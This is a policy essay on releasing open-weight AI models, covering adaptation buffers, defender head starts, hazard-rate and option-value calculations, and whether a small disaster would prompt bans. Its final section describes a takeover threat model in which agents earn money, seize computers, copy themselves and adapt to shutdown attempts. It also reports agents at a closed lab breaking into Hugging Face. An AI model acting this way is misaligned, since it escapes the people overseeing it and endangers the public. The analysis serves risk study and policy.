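Toner's adaptation buffer is the period that begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability, possibly before any model has it, and ends when the capability is widely available. In 2025 Toner thought this period had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had found in its own tests that its models were on the cusp of giving that help. The American policy on screening DNA orders, a defence of the kind Toner recommends, takes full effect only in October 2027, more than two years later.

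Developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back new capabilities. Z.ai, for example, paused for two weeks before it published GLM-5.3, a tenth of the 140 days between that release and the announcement of Mythos Preview. Forecasters can also lengthen the buffer by warning earlier, for instance by testing how much a model helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work. Earlier warning has the advantage that nobody has to wait for a useful model, but fewer people will probably act on a forecast than on evidence from a working model.

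A temporary delay is easier to enforce than the permanent controls that Toner opposes, but its value depends on how people use the time. Much of the preparation Toner suggests needs no advanced AI. For example, infrastructure operators can be taught about the coming threats, and people can plan how to restore services after an attack. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, a 2025 podcast interview, she also suggests ordinary police work, such as detecting plots early.

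Toner also doubts that the buffers will always be long enough. Someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would cut a buffer short without any new release. She also writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and political turmoil.

Fast progress shortens each buffer and also makes the buffers overlap. Suppose three threats each need a year of work from the same team of specialists, and each comes with a one-year buffer. The team can deal with all three in time if they arrive a year apart, but with only one if they arrive together.

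Toner expects a dangerous transition even if AI eventually helps defenders more than attackers, as some people in computer security predict. She calls their optimism naive about the period in between, because a teenager can use a new model soon after its release, while thousands of American infrastructure operators have to work through very old code and equipment that they can't update at will. However, she thinks people respond better to a transition than to a permanent state of danger.

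### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts defensive work by which step on the path to harm it interrupts. There are five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. A developer that withholds a model or adds safeguards acts on the first two steps. The rest of society can act on the last three, even after the weights are public.

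One of their examples is a criminal who uses a model to write spear-phishing emails, fraudulent messages tailored to the recipient, to break into a company's computers. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier. The company can hide its employees' contact details, and the state can make punishment likely. Defence makes the emails less likely to work, for instance through staff training, software that flags suspicious messages, and a rule that nobody opens the most sensitive files without a colleague's approval. Remedy limits the damage once the criminal is inside. If the company makes weapons and the criminal sells its designs to a foreign state, false documents planted among the real ones can mislead the buyer.

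Defensive measures take very different amounts of time. A company can remove a staff list from its website in an afternoon, but building convincing decoys may take months. So for most threats, defenders can use a quick partial measure while they work on a slower, complete one. For example, a hospital can install backup generators long before engineers have secured the whole power grid.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures the result. A society may know the right response and still not carry it out, they write, because the people who have to act haven't heard about it, their institutions lack money or skill, or countries fail to coordinate. Measures against smoking took decades after its harms were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages to allow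 more time, but more time doesn't remove any of these obstacles.

### The chance of a useful head start

Commey gives a formula for the value of a delay. The developer gives selected defenders a model today and publishes the weights after a delay *τ*. For the head start to be useful, the defenders must have working protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let *μ* be the rate at which defenders finish, so that they take 1/*μ* on average, and let *λ* be the rate at which attackers find substitutes. If both rates are constant and independent, the chance of a useful head start is

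*P* = *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − exp(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

The fraction is the chance that the defenders would finish before the attackers if the developer never published. If defenders finish at a rate of 12 a year and attackers at 2 a year, the defenders finish first 12 times out of 14. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the release.

The table assumes that attackers find a substitute after six months on average. All the inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

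| Average time to deploy protection | Delay before release | Chance of a useful head start | Chance if the developer never published |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Two weeks | 36% | 86% |
| One month | Six months | 86% | 86% |
| Two years | Six months | 14% | 20% |

If defenders need a month to put protection in place, a six-month delay achieves nearly everything that any delay could. If they need two years, even withholding the model permanently gives them only a one-in-five chance of doing so in time, because attackers can get what they need elsewhere. In Commey's own example, where protection takes two years and substitutes take three months, a one-year delay gives defenders an 11 percent chance.

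When protection takes a long time to put in place, defenders therefore need something other than a longer delay by one company. If governments and companies could cut that time from two years to six months, the chance in the table's last row would rise from 14 to 43 percent. It would rise to 52 percent if protection still took two years but every developer delayed release, so that substitutes took four years on average to appear and the delay could last two years.

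Lawfare similarly suggests that for hacking, a few weeks with Mythos might have been all that the makers of important software needed, whereas for biology, vaccines and stockpiles take much longer to prepare. A few weeks looks optimistic even for software, given that GLM-5.3 found a new flaw in Firefox after months of repairs by Mozilla.

The formula overstates the value of short delays because it assumes a constant rate, which means defenders might finish on the first day. Real repairs take some minimum time. If protection takes exactly one month, a two-week delay has no chance of giving defenders a useful head start, not the 36 percent chance the formula gives. The same is true of a six-month delay if protection takes exactly two years.

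In another respect, the formula is too strict, because it counts protection that is ready a day after the release as a failure. A vaccine that arrives three months after the weights are released could still save many lives.

It also describes only one defender. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each take a month on average to protect themselves, independently of one another. After six months, only two or three should still be exposed. But the chance that all 1,000 are protected is 8 percent, and a criminal who is willing to rob any hospital needs only one that is still exposed.

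### Who gets early access

*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) points out that a delay also holds back beneficial uses, some of them lifesaving, and makes a developer's claims about its model hard for outsiders to check. A delay also separates those who have the best AI from those who don't, and the Stimson Center fears that this will concentrate power over AI in a few hands.

Anthropic favoured large American companies when it first chose partners for Project Glasswing. That was a reasonable place to start, because a repair by a partner such as Apple or the Linux Foundation reaches a great many users. The choice also helped some maintainers of open-source software. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* says that these maintainers have mostly had to manage without advanced security tools, even though most of the world's critical infrastructure depends on their work.

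Hospitals, water companies and ports gain less from this. Many run old systems that they can't easily interrupt, and they compete for security staff with banks that pay more. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that such organisations used to get by because human attackers were scarce and most potential victims were too obscure to attract them. Cheap AI attacks could end that protection.

Foreign defenders can also lose access because of another government's decision. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that a US export order in June 2026 cut off ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, while some early testers, such as Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept their preview of Mythos. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that high prices or a lack of infrastructure can also leave a country's defenders without access.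 However long the delay, defenders who get the model only when everyone else does have no head start unless they can protect themselves without it.

Giving more defenders early access also makes a leak more likely. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dan Lorenc, whose company published October's PHP fixes too soon. Lorenc's team heard on a Friday that something was coming in PHP and found the flaw on its own by that night. An attacker with the same hint might have found it too. Commey's formula omits such leaks, which would raise *λ*. Adding a recipient therefore gives one more defender a head start but may shorten the time available to all of them.

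Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that restricting access to closed models mostly hurts defenders, because attackers already have open-weight models that nobody monitors. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before they release it. Saxe therefore wants developers to offer their best hacking capabilities widely, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

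This is a good argument against giving a closed model to only a few dozen companies, but a weaker one for publishing weights, which Saxe also favours, because a developer can sell monitored access to thousands of hospitals while keeping the weights private. Some criminals would get past the monitoring, but the developer could still close their accounts.

### Why defenders may not use the time

Early access to a model does not necessarily make repairs faster. Aspen Digital's *beyond model restrictions* finds that Mythos and other new models let people discover more flaws, and do so faster, but that repairs have not sped up to match. Engineers still have to test each patch because a faulty one can cause serious disruption. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

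Ee and Kraprayoon compare defenders wasting a head start to China's experience with covid-19. Strict controls kept the virus mostly out for about two years, but in that time too few elderly people, who were the most vulnerable, were vaccinated, and the Chinese vaccines were less effective than Western ones. When the controls ended, a wave of deaths followed.

Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to avoid a similar outcome in cybersecurity by deciding which organisations need help first, paying for tools that fit their systems, and sending engineers to install them. Some of this has begun. ARPA-H, an American health research agency, is spending more than $40 million on software that finds and patches flaws in hospital systems. One team will test the software on digital copies of hospital networks.

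On September 3, 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3 nine days earlier, so the help came too late to prepare those services before hacking at that level became publicly available. It could still prepare them for the next open-weight model.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, calls the present a "defender's window", a period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. It also lists problems that have persisted for decades, including weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. Lack of time is probably not the main reason organisations haven't fixed them. A few more months would help only if organisations were also given money for the work or required to do it.

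Commey suggests tying early access to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than to a set length of time. That would show whether defenders are using the time. But a developer can't wait until every clinic has protected its systems, because a rival may publish a substitute first.

### Which release policy is best?

Each of the four policies that Commey compares comes out best in some of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

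| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model closed | 18.3% | Severe casual misuse, and attackers who are slow to find substitutes |
| Give selected defenders early access, then publish with safeguards | 31.3% | Fairly high misuse, but large benefits from wide defensive use |
| Publish with safeguards at once | 43.6% | Moderate misuse, and many defenders who can contribute |
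| Publish with minimal restrictions at once | 6.8% | Very low misuse |

These shares are not probabilities, so it is more useful to look at how they change with the assumptions. Keeping the model closed is best in 2.5 percent of the combinations with the least casual misuse and in 38.2 percent of those with the most. The share of combinations in which keeping it closed is best also falls from 31.5 to 6.5 percent as the assumed benefits of open weights rise from the lowest quarter of their range to the highest.

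Early access followed by publication is narrowly the best policy under Commey's central assumptions. The best delay under those assumptions is 1.72 years, whereas OpenAI took nine months to release all of GPT-2. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum that the calculation allows. In many of the cases where early access is best, another policy also does almost as well.

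Commey probably overstates the benefit of publishing with safeguards. The calculations assume that removable safeguards deter between 30 and 85 percent of casual misuse. That may be right for people who use the original model, but not for those who download a version whose safeguards someone else has already removed.

The calculations also assume that closed access reaches few defenders. Commey sets defensive reach at 1.00 for open weights, 0.48 for early access given to selected defenders, and 0.18 for a closed model, and never varies these numbers. If a developer followed Saxe's advice and sold monitored access widely, a closed model would reach many more defenders, and keeping the weights private would be the best policy more often.

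According to Commey, nobody has measured how long defenders take to go from getting a model to having working protection. The number of Project Glasswing fixes that had reached users by August 25 would be a better guide to whether 140 days was enough than the number of flaws found.

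## Can a danger that fades still do permanent damage?

A released AI model can cause lasting damage before defenders catch up, even if they eventually do. How likely this is depends on how quickly the danger fades and whether it fades completely.

### Adding up a fading risk

The hazard rate of a release is the chance per year that it leads to some particular disaster, given that the disaster has not happened yet. If the rate at time *t* is *h*(*t*), the chance of a disaster by time *T* is

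1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ *h*(*t*) d*t*).

The table compares three releases that each start with a risk of 2 percent a year. The numbers are invented.

| Yearly risk | Chance of disaster within 20 years |
|---|---|
| Halves every six months | 1.4% |
| Falls at the same speed towards a floor of 0.5% | 10.5% |
| Stays at 2% | 33% |

In the first row, the chance is still 1.4 percent even if the period never ends, because nearly all the risk comes early. A risk that halves every six months adds up to the same total as about 8.7 months at its starting level, and half of that total falls in the first six months. If the risk took two years to halve, the chance would be 5.6 percent.

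In the second row, the floor accounts for about 90 percent of the risk, so a forecast that the danger will mostly fade is of little use without an estimate of how much will remain. For a hacking model, the floor depends on how many old devices and neglected programs stay in use. For a model that can guide someone through making a known pathogen, the floor may be close to the starting level, since neither the pathogen nor the human body changes.

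The hazard rate should include only the risk that the release adds. If a rival released an equivalent model, the rate would fall even though the public would be no safer.

The size of the harm matters as much as its probability. A 33 percent chance of a billion-dollar theft is an expected loss of $330 million. A 1.4 percent chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people is an expected loss of about 140,000 lives, even though the danger of a new attack is almost gone within two years. An outbreak that starts in the third month also keeps spreading after the AI model has become obsolete. Commey's economic model takes the cost of these irreversible losses as an input, so it doesn't determine how much weight a catastrophe deserves.

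### What waiting is worth

A developer that withholds a model today can still publish it next year, but it can't take back a model it has published. Economists have studied choices of this kind since the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows what it is worth in its natural state. Waiting has an extra value in such cases, which economists call option value or, to distinguish it from an older idea, quasi-option value.

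OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates this with a forest that its owner could clear for farming. If the owner waits one period, they learn whether the forest contains valuable genetic information. Keeping the forest is worth 320 in total if it does and 60 if it doesn't, while clearing it after the wait is worth 140 either way. An owner who waits can keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second, which at even odds is worth 230 on average. An owner who leaves the forest standing for now but must settle its later use before learning anything can get at most 190, by keeping it for good. Learning before choosing is therefore worth 40. Clearing the forest at once is worth more than committing to keep it but less than waiting.

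Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If *B*₀ is the later benefit of leaving the land alone and *B*₁ the later benefit of developing it, the option value is

E[max(*B*₀, *B*₁)] − max(E[*B*₀], E[*B*₁]),

where E stands for the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the average result of choosing after the facts are known, and the second is the best average result of choosing before. The difference can't be negative, and it doesn't depend on the owner being afraid of risk. But Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has this value only if the decision maker learns something in the meantime.

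The same reasoning applies to weights. Suppose publishing a model brings 5 units of benefit, waiting a year reduces that by half a unit, and a disaster would do 100 units of harm. There is a 90 percent chance that the danger halves every six months and a 10 percent chance that it stays at 2 percent a year for 20 years. Publishing now has a small positive value on average, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. If waiting a year would reveal whether the danger fades or persists, waiting is much better, because the developer can then publish only if it fades. The table gives this result and two variations.

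| What the developer would learn in a year | Value of publishing now | Value of waiting, then choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the danger fades | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Nothing, because the danger is known to fade | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Whether a disaster would cost 100 units (90% likely) or 1,000 (10%), with a danger known to fade | 2.3 | 2.8 |

If the danger is sure to fade, the developer has no reason to wait. In the second row, it would publish next year whatever happened, so the delay only forfeits half a unit of benefits. Waiting makes sense again when a catastrophe is possible. In the third row, even a 1.4 percent chance of losing 1,000 units outweighs all the model's benefits, so it is worth finding out whether the loss could be that large.

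This argument for waiting assumes that the developer will have an answer by the end of the year. For hacking it might, because it can watch how customers use a closed version and count how many flaws software makers have repaired. In biology, a year without an attack would reveal little, because attacks are so rare. The developer would have to spend the year running something like Active Site's laboratory trial, with newer models and more participants. The argument also assumes that the developer controls the outcome. If a rival publishes an equivalent model in March, the developer can't keep that capability from the public by waiting until December.

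Delay can cause irreversible losses too. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where waiting for better science avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Similarly, delaying the release of an open-weight model could mean that a patient dies before researchers find a drug the model would have helped them find. In the first row of the table, waiting remains the better choice unless the delay loses more than about 3.1 of the 5 units.

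Option value may also matter less than the basic estimates of benefit and harm. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified saving more forest, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. Similarly, people who disagree about open weights often disagree about whether a disaster would do 100 units of harm or 1,000.

### Would a small disaster come first?

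Society could also keep its options open by letting companies publish model weights and stepping in at the first sign of serious harm. Scott Alexander argues for roughly this in an August 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten. He describes himself as neutral on open weights. He doubts they will last, but he doesn't want to spend effort on banning them.

His argument starts from a theory of politics, drawn from the September 11 attacks, covid-19 and the Hugging Face break-in. He argues that people hate paying to prepare for a disaster but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, once one happens. Campaigning for early action therefore takes a lot of resources and usually fails, so it makes sense only when waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

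Alexander thinks hacking clearly doesn't meet that condition, because governments would ban open-weight models long before the internet collapsed. He finds bioterrorism scarier but reaches the same conclusion. In Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by people outside governments, the median number of deaths is zero, and classic agents such as anthrax and ricin don't scale up to mass killing. AI should make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attack might kill two people with anthrax letters instead of one. He expects that to be enough for a ban.

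The counterargument he takes most seriously is that nobody might attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. He replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would alarm governments.

The hazard formula shows roughly how much that reply matters. Suppose people attempt one AI-assisted biological attack every two years on average, and AI takes a year to go from doubling attackers' effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand. The chance of at least one attempt in that year is only 39 percent. If AI also makes attempts four times as frequent, the chance is 86 percent. Violent groups are trying the tools. Semafor, citing the New York Times, reports that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks. But an attempt is a warning only if somebody notices it and discovers that AI was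 involved, which is less likely when the attack kills nobody.

Alexander's argument is harder to apply to contagious pathogens, because their spread has a threshold. If each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, a single case leads to about ten in total and the outbreak dies out, perhaps without anyone realising it was an attack. If each infects 1.1 others, the outbreak can keep growing. A small improvement by the attacker could therefore turn an unnoticed failure into an epidemic. The gradual increase Alexander expects is more plausible for poisons and for anthrax, which hardly spreads between people.

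The political half of the theory has had a weak early test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited Congress the same summer that the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident did "not really" come up, according to reporters' notes reproduced in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. But governments do sometimes act early. In November, the White House made DNA screening a condition of federal research money without waiting for an AI-assisted attack.

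Even a prompt ban would come too late for models already published, since nobody can recall them, as Özcan and colleagues point out. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Cloud companies are an obvious chokepoint for the largest models, but not for models that run on a desktop computer. A ban in one country also wouldn't stop developers in another, and the leading open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese.

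Alexander's argument can still hold against this reply if the first attack uses a weak model. A ban would then leave that model in circulation but prevent the publication of stronger ones. The argument fails if the model used in the first small attack was already capable of a much larger one. That could happen because the first attacker was clumsy, or because later training and better software made the same weights more capable. After a ban, defenders could still repair software, so the hacking danger from existing copies would keep falling, but the risk from a pathogen would remain at its floor.

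### Copies that act without oversight

Alexander makes an exception for a takeover by a hostile superintelligence, which he expects to come without useful warning. An open-weight model could contribute to loss of control if someone ran it as an agent and could not or would not stop it.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how this might happen. An agent earns money, rents or takes over computers, installs copies of itself on them, and adapts to attempts to shut it down. By 2025, models could already do parts of this, such as setting up cloud servers, writing code that spreads itself, and copying their own weights out of simple security set-ups. API monitoring would not cover an agent that did all of it reliably, and shutting down one server would leave the other copies running. According to the survey, the copies best at surviving and spreading could come to dominate, until people could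 no longer restore control.

An open-weight model could skip one of these steps, because it would not have to steal its own weights. It would still have to keep earning or stealing enough to run its copies, and each uncompressed copy of Kimi K3, for example, needs roughly 21 H100 chips.

Defenders could contain such copies if they shut them down faster than the copies replicate. If each copy starts a new one every 20 days on average, and defenders find and shut down a copy after ten days on average, each copy makes an average of half a new copy and the population dies out. If the copies get better at hiding and last 40 days, each makes two new copies on average and the population doubles about every four weeks. Stronger AI systems could help defenders find copies sooner and fix the flaws through which they spread.

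Alexander relies on such systems. If the closed models are aligned, he expects their lead to give about six months of warning, and he thinks the balance would favour the defenders afterwards too. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a more ambitious hope, from a RAND paper, of protecting critical infrastructure even against a superintelligence. It also points out that even open-source AI would no longer threaten humanity's survival if people could reliably stop a harmful AI system at the moment it tried to do harm, though this would be difficult.

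Defenders would also have to work out who or what was responsible for an attack. This was a central need for participants in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, who played a US National Security Council committee responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. It would be especially difficult with an open-weight model, since the same weights could be running for a criminal, a government or nobody.

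Containing the copies once would not be enough, because anyone with the weights could start new ones, and some people would do it on purpose. In April 2023 an anonymous programmer gave an agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. ChaosGPT was far too weak to do any damage, but someone could give a more capable model the same goal at any time. The hazard rate therefore stays above some minimum for as long as defenders can't reliably stop the model.

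Toner does not extend the case for adaptation buffers to this risk, because people have no experience adapting to machines more capable than themselves. The argument also does not apply to frontier targets. Toner thinks chip export controls are useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands.

Loss of control could depend on how capable an AI system is relative to its defenders, or only on whether it reaches a fixed level of capability. If the system has to overpower the defenders' strongest systems, the danger comes mainly from frontier models, and an older open-weight model becomes less dangerous as the frontier advances. If it only has to survive unnoticed on poorly secured computers, a fixed level of capability may be enough, and that level gets cheaper to reach every year.

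Some people think open-weight models distract from the larger danger. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) worries most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. danielms argues that current open-weight models are neither intelligent enough nor able to work for long enough to do that, and that smaller developers lack the computing power to use them for it. In danielms's view, the leading companies' internal models are far ahead at AI research, and their lead is probably growing. danielms therefore wants governments to stop frontier development and thinks this doesn't require a ban on open weights. danielms discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, but the argument about computing power doesn't depend on that. The programmer antirez also wrote in July that open models were not yet that dangerous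 and that the most important safeguards belong inside the laboratories, under common rules.

The Hugging Face break-in supports this view, since the agents that escaped were running an unreleased model at a closed laboratory. But according to the notes that thezvi reproduces, the model responsible has been permanently deactivated, which nobody could do to a model whose weights were public.

If the closed laboratories stop, as danielms wants, their lead would also be temporary. If the AI Futures Project's estimate is right, open-weight developers would reach today's frontier about a year later, and a rule against frontier development would then have to cover them too.
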